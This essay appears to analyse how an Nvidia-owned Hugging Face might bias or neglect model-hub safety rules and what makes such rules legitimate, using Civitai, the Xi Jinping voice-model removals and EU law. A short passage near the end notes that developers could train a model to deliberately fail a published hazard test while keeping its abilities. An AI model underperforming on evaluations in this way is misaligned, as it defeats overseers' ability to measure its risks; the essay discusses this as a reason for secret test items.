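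None of the reported questions concerns hazardous models. Competition officials might stop Nvidia from using a safety rule against a rival, but it is not their job to ask whether the hub has enough safety rules.

### A hypothetical hazard threshold

Suppose a chip company owns a hub and publishes a language model called Harbour, and a competitor publishes one called Lantern. Both models and all the numbers here are hypothetical. The hub's safety team wants to restrict models that are too good at hacking, so it tests both on 400 known browser flaws, much as Anthropic tested GLM-5.3. Lantern builds working exploits for 46 flaws (11.5%) and Harbour for 36 (9%). The team then requires an identity check for any model that scores 10% or more, which restricts Lantern but not Harbour.

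The team can defend 10% quite honestly, as a round number that catches the more capable model. But a threshold of 8% would have caught both models and one of 12% neither. The test can't reliably tell the two apart anyway. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference between the scores is:

**√(0.115 × 0.885 ÷ 400 + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.021**

That is 2.1 percentage points, and the models are 2.5 points apart. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

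The commercial effect could still be large. If Lantern has a million users a month and the identity check puts off 40% of new and returning users, Lantern loses 400,000 users. If a quarter of those switch to Harbour, Harbour gains 100,000.

The team could have favoured Harbour without anyone intending to. Its members probably know Harbour's developers, who can point out a fault in the test before the score becomes final, while Lantern's developers have no such chance. The team tested hacking because it was in the news, but a test of writing scam messages might have reversed the ranking. They had also seen both scores when they set the threshold at 10%, which spared them awkward meetings about restricting the owner's best-known model.

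Nvidia's published pledges would not clearly rule out a decision like this, because Lantern would still be on the hub and its users could run it on any cloud and any chip. The hub could prevent most of the problem by setting the threshold before testing any models and by treating models alike when the test can't distinguish between them. Otherwise, outsiders would suspect that the hub's owner had influenced the decision, as they did when Microsoft-owned GitHub removed code that exploited Microsoft's software.

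A sensible rule can favour the hub owner's chips. If a hub required every image app to use an approved nudity filter that ran quickly only on the owner's hardware, the filter would protect people from deepfakes, but it would also be a reason to buy that hardware.

Testing models before release creates another problem, because the hub would see competitors' models before anyone else. Even without such tests, Nvidia will learn from the hub which models and datasets are becoming popular, possibly weeks before news outlets report it, as the analyst Naveen Chhabra told SiliconANGLE. A thorough gatekeeper would collect more sensitive information, including the weaknesses of models that compete with its owner's.

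### Why Nvidia might enforce too little

For Nvidia the opposite risk seems greater. It gives its open models away and makes its money mainly from chips, so a rival's popular model is usually good for business, provided people run it on Nvidia hardware. Forlini explains that this matters more now because large customers such as OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft are designing their own chips, and Nvidia expects open models to become a main source of revenue. Anyone who runs their own model, whether a hospital or a fraudster, has to buy or rent chips for it.

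Nvidia has also campaigned for open models. Huang signed the July letter against restricting open weights and has urged lawmakers and President Trump to support American developers of open models. In November, Nvidia said it had more than $100 billion in commitments for its own computing capacity over the next five years, with a growing share for training open models, according to Mint. A strict hub would undercut Nvidia's campaign. If Hugging Face announced that GLM-5.3 was too dangerous to host, supporters of a law against such models could cite the announcement as evidence.

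An owner can weaken moderation without ordering anyone to leave a model up, by approving a small budget for moderators and a large one for growth, so that reports pile up. Outsiders would have trouble distinguishing this from ordinary cost-cutting, or from the leniency Hugging Face already showed before Nvidia agreed to buy it. To learn whether the purchase makes a difference, researchers should measure now how long the hub takes to act on reports, and again a year after the deal closes.

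Enforcement could also improve. Huang's announcement lists safety and model evaluation among the areas where Nvidia's engineers can help, and Nvidia can afford far more moderators than a company with $150 million in revenue. It also has more to lose from a scandal. These incentives don't settle what Nvidia will do, but they are a reason to check. It might be lenient towards nearly every model and strict towards the few that run best on another company's chips, so checking for only one kind of bias could miss the other.

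### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai changed its rules in 2025 under pressure from payment companies, which had no stake in which models succeeded. It relied on payment processors to handle card transactions for memberships and a site currency used to generate images. 404 Media reported that the site tightened its content rules that April under pressure from these processors. The changes did not satisfy its card processor, which stopped serving Civitai in May. Within days Civitai banned models of real people, citing new laws in the United States and Europe. It also told users that specialist payment companies required the ban before they would continue talks.

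Civitai's ban was good for the women in the pictures. Journalists had been reporting on the site's deepfake models since 2023, but Civitai removed them only when it was threatened with losing card payments. Pressure from payment companies is still a poor way to make rules, because they judge content by whether it might lose them money or embarrass them. That standard happens to exclude deepfakes of real people, but it can also exclude lawful erotic art, and the April rules banned some purely fictional sexual themes. Uploaders who objected could complain to Civitai, which hadn't really made the decision, but they had no relationship with the payment processor that had.

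Pressure from payment processors also affects hubs unevenly. A site that sells nothing has no card payments to lose. Hugging Face, where many of the banned models turned up, earns much of its money from business customers and would probably survive without individuals' $9 subscriptions. Small hubs that charge hobbyists are the most exposed to a processor's demands, but they aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

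Cloud companies could impose limits in a similar way. Hugging Face relies on outside firms for paid inference and on Amazon and Microsoft for one-click deployment, and any of them could refuse to run a model. A refusal would do less damage than losing card payments did to Civitai, because the file would stay on the hub. A company that supplied the hub's storage could demand more. Nvidia's money and hardware might make Hugging Face less dependent on such partners but more dependent on Nvidia.

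A hub can't always refuse a partner's demand, but it can at least tell users which rules came from a partner, as Civitai did, so they know where to direct their objections.

### Binding promises

A competition authority could make Nvidia's pledges conditions of approving the purchase. Useful conditions would go further than the pledges, requiring the hub to rank Nvidia's models by the same criteria as everyone else's, put them through the same hazard tests and publish the results. They would also give developers somewhere to complain.

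Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, completed in 2020, is a discouraging precedent. China approved it on seven conditions and kept two of them secret. In September 2025 Chinese regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*. Nvidia said the finding related to its compliance with US export controls. If so, it faced conflicting demands from two governments. China was still applying the conditions five years later, so merger conditions can last after the news coverage ends. But outsiders can't check a secret condition, and a government may enforce one for reasons that have little to do with competition.

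Regulators sometimes decide that promises are not enough. In 2020, Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, which licenses chip designs to hundreds of competing companies. Nvidia abandoned the deal in 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it. Like Arm's, Hugging Face's value depends on rivals trusting it, though a developer can copy a model to another website far more easily than a phone maker can switch to a different chip design.

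Non-discrimination conditions don't stop a hub from being lenient, because a hub that ignores reports about every developer's models still treats all developers equally. A badly written condition could make the problem worse, because a hub that had promised to carry all models on the same terms might cite that promise as a reason not to remove an undressing app.

### Separate safety staff

The hub could also keep sales staff out of its safety decisions. The owner couldn't cut the safety team's budget mid-year, the team's head would report to independent directors, and the team would send any case involving the owner's own models to outsiders. The team would also keep test results on rivals' models from the owner's engineers.

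Separate reporting lines won't be enough to make the safety team independent if its pay depends on Nvidia's share price. The $1 billion set aside to retain Hugging Face's employees is in equity, so moderators may end up owning shares in Nvidia, whose models and chips their decisions affect. People with a large part of their savings in a company tend to sympathise with it, even if no single decision of theirs would noticeably move its share price. Paying the safety team in cash instead would be a cheap precaution.

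Separation is still worth having, mainly because it creates a record. An executive who wants a decision changed has to ask somebody outside the usual chain of command, and that person can write the request down. Separation does less to stop an owner from keeping the team small, unless the independent directors also set the team's budget.

### Outside audit

An auditor could look for both leniency and favouritism. Reviewing a random sample of the hub's decisions would help to reveal leniency. To check for favouritism, the auditor would compare how the hub treats its owner's models with how it treats rivals' models that pose a similar hazard.

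It is difficult to compare how a hub treats its owner's models and those of competitors, because few models come close to any threshold. Suppose the hub reviews ten borderline models from its owner and ten from competitors, and restricts two of the owner's and five of the competitors'. If the hub had restricted seven of the 20 at random, a gap at least that large in the owner's favour would have occurred about 17% of the time. An auditor with only these numbers couldn't prove bias or rule it out.

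Auditors would learn more by reading the records of individual cases. They could see whether the team chose a threshold before or after it saw the scores, and whether the owner's developers got a second test that others didn't. They could also ask reviewers to judge test results with the developers' names removed. This requires access to internal messages and unpublished results, which a hub is unlikely to grant unless a regulator or a contract requires it. The auditor also needs to be independent of the hub. If Nvidia could choose the auditor, pay the fee and decide what to publish, the audit would be little more credible than Nvidia's own assurances.

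### Non-profit or public ownership

A non-profit hub would have no shareholders and would not sell chips. It would still need storage, computing and a way to take payments, so cloud and payment companies could pressure it as they did Civitai. Its donors might also have their own interests, particularly if they were AI companies. And it might want a large catalogue as much as a business does, since universities and foundations like to see high user numbers.

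A rich government could afford to build a public model hub. Hugging Face raised $395 million from investors in ten years, about 3% of what Nvidia has agreed to pay for it. Attracting Hugging Face's 18 million users would be much harder. A new public hub would probably start as a second host for important models, which would still be useful because developers could turn to it if Hugging Face treated them unfairly.

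Government ownership replaces commercial interests with political ones. China asked GitHub to remove software that imitated Xi Jinping's voice, and a state might make similar requests of a hub it owned. In the United States, the First Amendment would limit a government hub's power to remove models for the opinions in their output, so such a hub might be closer to a neutral host than Hugging Face is. Public and non-profit hubs would both face pressure, but neither would profit from sales of graphics cards to people who run hazardous models.

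An independent audit with real access seems the most useful of these remedies for an Nvidia-owned hub, because it can detect both favouritism and leniency. Binding conditions would be the most practical way to secure that access, and authorities can still impose them before the deal closes.

### Fewer judgements to corrupt

Supporters of neutral hosting have a simpler answer, which is to give the hub fewer judgements to make. If the hub in the example had no hazard threshold, its owner couldn't benefit from where the threshold was set. The hub wouldn't need to test Lantern, so it wouldn't learn Lantern's weaknesses, and an auditor would have fewer decisions to examine. Favouritism is hard to prove from a handful of borderline cases, so this is a strong argument for keeping hazard rules few and specific.

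A hub that hosts every model still has to decide which ones to show first. Its owner could keep hosting a competitor's model but show its own at the top of the search results, preselect it in the box where visitors try out a model, and use it in every example in the documentation. Many people would never change the default. Since downloads are already concentrated on a few popular models, a place near the top of a list may be worth more to a developer than a promise of equal storage.

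Neutral hosting also gives an owner like Nvidia much of what it wants. Nvidia could no longer use the hub to restrict a competitor on safety grounds, but it has only a modest reason to do so. It has a stronger reason to avoid removing hazardous but lawful models, and a neutral hub would not have to remove them.

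## What would make a hub's safety rules legitimate

Legitimacy gives people a reason to accept a rule even when they disagree with it, as the losing side in a lawsuit usually accepts the judgement. Hugging Face is a Delaware company, but its content policy binds students in Nairobi and laboratories in Seoul who had no part in writing it and can't vote out the people who did. Giving a hub independent directors or a non-profit owner would not explain why people outside it should accept its rules.

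Kate Klonick, a law professor, studied an earlier version of this problem in *The New Governors* (2018), a history of how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter came to make rules about speech. Facebook's early moderators worked from about a page of things to delete, with no theory behind the list. As the company grew and hired moderators abroad, it wrote rules detailed enough for all of them to apply in the same way. Klonick compares the result to a legal system, but worries that users have no fair chance to take part in it and no direct way to hold the companies to account. Hugging Face similarly had no policy when it made its decisions about GPT-4chan, and has since published a long list of restricted content.

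### Consent to the terms

The simplest defence of the rules is that everybody agreed to them. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who accesses the website consents to all the company's terms and policies. Changes take effect ten days after the company posts them, and continued use of the site counts as acceptance. The company may close an account "with or without cause" and with or without notice.

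In 1748 the philosopher David Hume argued against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He compared a poor man who stays to a passenger who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Leaving a hub is much easier, because a developer can put the same file on GitHub, so staying does count as some consent to the hub's rules. It counts for less when most of the developer's audience uses that hub.

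The argument that users consented to a hub's rules also can't be used to tell good decisions from bad ones. Hugging Face's terms let it remove content "at our sole discretion", so on this argument users have consented to every removal, including the arbitrary ones.

Consent also does nothing for people outside the hub, such as a woman whose photograph someone else uploads to an undressing app. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) makes consent a core value, and the policy requires explicit consent from the people the content represents. Hugging Face would not accept that a woman had agreed to a deepfake because she visited a website and did not leave within ten days.

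### Good results

Safety rules might instead deserve acceptance because they prevent harm. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane considered this kind of argument for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which, like hubs, make rules for people who can't vote them out. They thought the consent of states was too weak a standard for legitimacy and that worldwide democracy was unrealistic.

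In their view, such an institution must not persistently violate basic human rights, must provide benefits people could not get from a feasible alternative, and must broadly do what it claims to do. Outsiders also need enough reliable information to check whether it meets these conditions, and a real chance to challenge its goals.

Hugging Face is useful, but that doesn't show that its safety rules work. AI Forensics' tests of its image editors showed that it has a poor record of doing what it claims, and outsiders can't check how many harmless models it removes.

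Even excellent results would not be enough to make a hub's safety rules legitimate. Civitai's ban on models of real people probably prevented a lot of abuse, but that did not give the card processors behind it the right to make the rules.

### Approval by a public authority

Unlike a company, an elected government has a claim to make rules, so a hub might gain legitimacy by basing its rules on what a government requires. Hugging Face did something like this in 2025, when it changed its terms after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns about its compliance. Account holders must now try to minimise the risk of anyone using the models they upload to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act, eSafety can take enforcement action.

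Few people would object to the aim, but eSafety describes the duty as covering all account holders. A regulator that answers to Australians has in effect made a rule for people in other countries, such as Brazil. ConductAtlas labels the same clause as one for Australian users, so it is easy to misunderstand who is bound by it. The clause also requires "appropriate steps" before an upload, but the developer of a general image model would have little idea which steps are enough.

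The argument also depends on which government's approval counts. If any government's approval were enough, China's would justify removing satire about its president. A supporter could accept only governments that answer to voters and courts, and let each one make rules only for its own territory. The European Union has gone further in regulating how platforms make decisions, while leaving them considerable freedom to set their own rules on lawful content.

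### Fair procedure

In *Digital Constitutionalism* (2018), the Australian legal scholar Nicolas Suzor argues for judging platforms by rule-of-law values. His criteria are whether users consented to the rules, whether the rules are clear and reasonably stable, whether the company applies them equally, and whether it enforces them fairly. He found that the terms of 14 large social media platforms did badly by these standards. Contract law is part of the reason, because it is mostly concerned with whether users agreed and puts few limits on what a company can do afterwards.

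A fair procedure lets the uploader of EchoVoice find the rule on voice cloning, learn why the hub applied it and challenge the decision before someone who will listen. The uploader doesn't have to like the rule. A hub can provide all of this itself, without waiting for a government or for proof that its rules work.

Hugging Face's approach fits poorly with Suzor's standard. The company prefers to weigh the tensions in each context and discuss them with its users, according to its ethics newsletter. This can lead to a more thoughtful decision about an unusual model, but it makes the next decision harder to predict.

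### From sole discretion to a written policy

Hugging Face launched its hub with no public terms. It introduced the sole-discretion clause in its May 2021 terms and kept it in the September 2022 terms. ConductAtlas found the clause still there in May 2026. The content policies of 2022 and 2023 therefore added a list of things the company would restrict, without giving up its freedom to remove anything else.

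The company's staff drafted the 2023 policy with input from several teams and gave an email address for comments. Users had less visible influence over the policy than GitHub's users had over its exploit policy.

Besides its clauses on purpose, effect and promotion, the 2023 list includes some that depend on rules written by somebody else.

| What the clause turns on | Wording in the 2023 policy | What a moderator has to establish |
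|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sexual content "used or created for harassment"; proxies "primarily designed to bypass restrictions" | What the uploader made the file for |
| Effect | Content that "harms others" or "violates the privacy of a third party" | What happened to people, often outside the hub |
| Promotion | Content that "promotes or glorifies violence" or "promotes high-risk activities" | Whether the file or its page encourages something |
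| Another party's rule | Content that violates "an applicable License" or "any applicable law or regulation" | What that rule means and whether it covers the file |

EchoVoice could therefore pass under a clause about purpose and fail under the one about harm.

The current text keeps this mixture. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* covers clauses on harm and promotion, and its *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to systems. The copy captured in August 2026 was dated 10 April 2025 but included the duty that eSafety announced in November 2025. Unless Hugging Face made the change months before the announcement, it changed the text without updating the date.

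GitHub has a narrower rule for AI tools that make synthetic media. It bans projects that are designed for, encourage or promote the creation of child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub's staff look at the context, including how a project is configured and marketed. Developers control both, so they can predict the outcome better than under a rule about harm. But a tool with an innocent-looking page would be more likely to escape the ban.

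### Licences as rules written by strangers

A licence sets the conditions under which other people may use a developer's model or program. Hugging Face restricts content that violates an applicable licence and has no fixed list of licences it will enforce, so anyone who writes a licence can in effect write a rule for the hub.

Gorwa and Veale found that the licence for Falcon 180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi, forbids using the model to harm "living beings in any way", which might rule out pest control. They also found that Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, has a licence written only in Chinese that forbids users from breaking Chinese law. If Hugging Face enforced that condition everywhere, a Canadian developer could lose a model over speech that is legal in Canada, even if no Chinese official had asked Hugging Face to act.

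Hugging Face has promoted OpenRAIL, a family of licences that forbid uses such as trying to predict criminality. Their share of the hub's model repositories rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. A moderator enforcing one of these licences may have to decide what counts as harm, politics or crime prediction, whereas copyright complaints about photographs usually raise fairly simple questions about permission.

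### The Xi Jinping singing models

In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model called XiJinPing_Singing and an app named after Winnie the Pooh. Critics of China's president, Xi Jinping, often compare him to the bear. Both the model and the app came from an account called WitchHuntTV and used so-vits-svc, an open-source program that converts one singing voice into another. They presumably let people make Xi sing whatever they wanted.

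In *Ethical issue(s)*, the moderator julien-c gave two reasons for disabling the model. The usage terms of so-vits-svc prohibit "religious and political activities", and the hub's own rules prohibit impersonation without consent. julien-c disabled it "until further review" and invited replies from anyone who thought this was undue. The app was also disabled after the user arcadiaaa123 complained in *Legal issue(s)* that it broke the same clause. The moderator left that complaint online "for transparency".

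Users objected that Hugging Face was protecting Xi. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the hub still hosted models that did essentially the same thing for then-US president Joe Biden. The rule against impersonation can't explain the difference, though the clause in the software's terms could if the Biden models came from other software. Hugging Face didn't treat all the Xi apps alike either. arcadiaaa123 made the identical complaint about another one, and the stored copy of that page shows no reply from staff and the app still running.

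The licence argument had problems too. One user pointed out that so-vits-svc carried the AGPL, a standard open-source licence, and argued that its developers had broken that licence by adding their own terms. It is also doubtful whether a condition on the training software extends to a voice model trained with it. Hugging Face acted without publicly answering either question.

Hugging Face's public log of takedown requests dates the one about the singing model to 22 August 2023. The company at first redacted the entry. After journalists reported on a draft of Gorwa and Veale's paper, it restored part of the entry and attributed the request to the rights holder. Hugging Face's *takedown notices* now lists so-vits-svc as the requesting party for both this request and the 2022 removal of a Xi text-to-speech model.

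The entry is still only 218 bytes long, according to the log's Hugging Face file listing, which is enough for a couple of sentences. The entry for the Winnie the Pooh app, dated 24 October, is 80 bytes, and Gorwa and Veale found no request in it. Hugging Face's entry from the day before, for a request from diu.mil (the web address of a US military innovation unit), is ten times as long.

It is unclear whether there was official pressure. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint about another app, arcadiaaaaa claimed to be a co-author of so-vits-svc. That fits Hugging Face's account, though anyone can make that claim. An author living in China might have feared the authorities without ever hearing from them. China had blocked Hugging Face by the time the story came out, so if the company was trying to please Beijing, it had gained little. None of this rules out a private request from an official to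 the author or the company.

Other complaints on the hub were cruder. In *Legal issue(s)*, frankerpy demanded protection for "the President's personal information" but left in a placeholder instead of naming the infringement. The page shows no reply from staff.

GitHub was more open about the request it received in January 2021 to remove software that imitated Xi's voice. It published the letter, so anyone can see that it came from a Beijing industry association and relied on Chinese law rather than a licence. GitHub posts such requests because it is "concerned about Internet censorship", and it warns readers that posting a request is not a judgment of its merit.

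The request to GitHub was openly made under Chinese law, while Hugging Face attributes the one it received to a private developer. There can be good reasons to protect a private person's name, but Hugging Face could have published the text of the request without the name and stated whether any government had contacted the company.

### Six procedural tests

In 2018 a group of civil society organisations and academics, including Suzor, published the Santa Clara Principles on content moderation. They asked companies to publish the number of removals, tell users what had been removed and why, and offer a timely appeal, heard by someone who had not made the original decision. A 2021 revision added requests for clear rules and more openness about governments' involvement. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, has considered a report with similar requests, including support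 for independent bodies to settle disputes.

The EU turned much of this into law in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Article 14 requires a company to publish clear terms, including how it moderates content, and to enforce them proportionately and with respect for users' fundamental rights. Article 17 requires a host to give the affected user specific reasons for a restriction and explain how to challenge it. This covers demotion as well as removal, so a hub that deliberately ranks a model lower for breaking its rules has to tell the uploader.

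Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, and a platform can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Together with the Santa Clara Principles, these articles suggest six tests.

| Test | Main basis | Hubs that the EU rule covers |
|---|---|---|
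| Published rule | Santa Clara; Article 14 | Any size |
| Stated reasons | Santa Clara; Article 17 | Any size |
| Notice to the uploader | Santa Clara; Article 17 | Any size, if the hub has the uploader's contact details |
| Appeal within the company | Santa Clara; Article 20 | Medium-sized and large |
| Independent review | Article 21 | Medium-sized and large |
| Public record | Santa Clara | None under these four articles |

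A hub counts as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and its annual turnover or balance sheet is no more than €10 million. Hugging Face is too big for that exemption. The Act also requires platforms of its size to send their reasons for removals to a public EU database.

The strictest duties apply only to platforms that about 10% of the EU's population, or roughly 45 million people, use each month. An August 2026 update to the official list of these platforms added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit, but no model hub (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). GitHub claimed only 11 to 12 million monthly users in the EU in August 2023. National authorities enforce the rules against smaller platforms. But the European Commission said in July 2026 that it was examining AI Forensics' findings about Hugging Face (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

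### How the Xi removals score

According to European Sources Online, the Act did not apply to all online intermediaries until 17 February 2024. The tests are therefore useful for judging what Hugging Face did well and badly in 2023, but not for proving that it broke the law.

The requirement for a published rule was partly met. The policy mentioned licences and consent, and the clause against political use was public. But the uploader would have had to know that the hub would enforce the usage terms of a program used to make the model and treat a satirical song as political activity.

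**Hugging Face partly met the requirement to state its reasons.** The moderator quoted the clause and named a second ground, which is more than many platforms do, but didn't mention the takedown request. If a notice led to such a decision today, Article 17 would require Hugging Face to tell the uploader.

**Notice: probably met.** The moderator posted on the model's own page, where the uploader could easily find it.

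Hugging Face barely met the requirement for appeal. The moderator invited objections to the first removal but set no deadline for the review, and the discussion shows no reply to the users who objected. Hugging Face handled another case better. A moderator flagged an app whose gallery broke the rules, but let the owner keep editing it, explained what to fix and offered to reinstate the app once it was fixed.

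**The requirement for independent review is not met.** The discussions mention no outside body. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's current policy recognises users' right to approach one and commits the company to taking part in good faith, but complaints to the company itself still have no deadline.

**The public record requirement was not met at first, then partly met.** A log existed, but it did not show the most important fact until reporters asked about it.

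The removals therefore did best on the tests that a single conscientious moderator can meet, and worst on those that require the company to open itself to outside scrutiny. The six tests don't directly measure equal treatment, although unequal treatment was the complaint users cared about most. A good public record would help, because people could compare how the hub treated Xi and Biden without relying on a journalist to search it.

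The tests also don't cover whether an uploader can appeal safely. Under US copyright law, an uploader who contests a takedown has to identify themselves, which someone mocking the Chinese president might be afraid to do. After the dispute over youtube-dl, GitHub set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar claims. It offered legal help in more than 40 cases between June 2021 and September 2023, though the number of developers who accepted isn't public. A fund like this wouldn't solve the problem for an uploader who needs to stay anonymous.

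Openness can hurt complainants too. Reporting a repository on Hugging Face opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. That suits a dispute about a software licence, but a woman who finds a model made to generate nude images of her may not want to discuss it in front of its users. In such cases, a hub should publish its decision but keep the complaint and the complainant's name private.

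A public record is also less useful when it is incomplete. Hugging Face's log listed 15 requests from June 2022 to July 2024, and staff were still updating it in 2026. It records requests the company receives, so removals that staff initiate might not appear there. GitHub, which works on a much larger scale, removed 47,228 projects over copyright complaints in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*.

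### Speed, evasion and values

None of the six tests requires a hub to hold a hearing before it restricts a model. Article 17 lets a host give its reasons when it imposes the restriction, and the appeal can follow. People can copy a model's weights within hours, so a hub that waited for an appeal would often act too late. Wrongly blocking EchoVoice for a week would delay its developer by that long, but a hub can't get back the copies people make of a hacking model it wrongly left up.

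The greater danger is that a temporary block becomes permanent because nobody returns to it. Hugging Face disabled the Xi model pending further review, and the discussion doesn't show a result. If blocks expired after, say, 14 days unless a second moderator confirmed them, the hub could still act quickly, but no block would become permanent without a second look. When users upload thousands of banned models in batches, one explanation could cover a whole batch, as long as each uploader could still point out a mistake.

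Publishing rules also makes them easier to evade. If a hub tests hacking ability on a known list of browser flaws, a developer can train a model to fail on that list and keep its other skills. A hub could publish its threshold and the abilities it tests but keep the test items secret, as schools do with exam questions. It could also change the items and let an independent reviewer see them. The evidence packs that Gorwa and Veale propose would likewise need to withhold details that might help an attacker from the public but show them to an independent reviewer.

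A hub gains less from keeping a rule secret when the rule depends on a model's intended purpose. Uploaders already know not to name a model "Scam Caller", and hiding the policy would mostly keep honest developers from following it.

A fair procedure can't settle whose values the rules should reflect. Suppose Hugging Face had published a clear ban on political songs, given full reasons, heard an appeal, accepted outside review and disclosed the full request. It would have passed all six tests and still removed satire that international human rights norms protect. Hugging Face's emphasis on consent is also a choice about values. Most people would let a private citizen veto a fake song in their voice, but many wouldn't let a president do the same.

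Buchanan and Keohane's minimum standard, respect for basic human rights, would rule out some rules, including a general ban on mocking presidents. It would still leave plenty of disagreement about erotic art, hacking tools and models that answer any question. A hub can handle part of that disagreement by applying each country's law only in that country, as GitHub apparently did with the software that imitated Xi. That works for a song, but someone can download an exploit-building model in one country and use it against a hospital in another, so for such a model the hub has to choose one rule for everybody.
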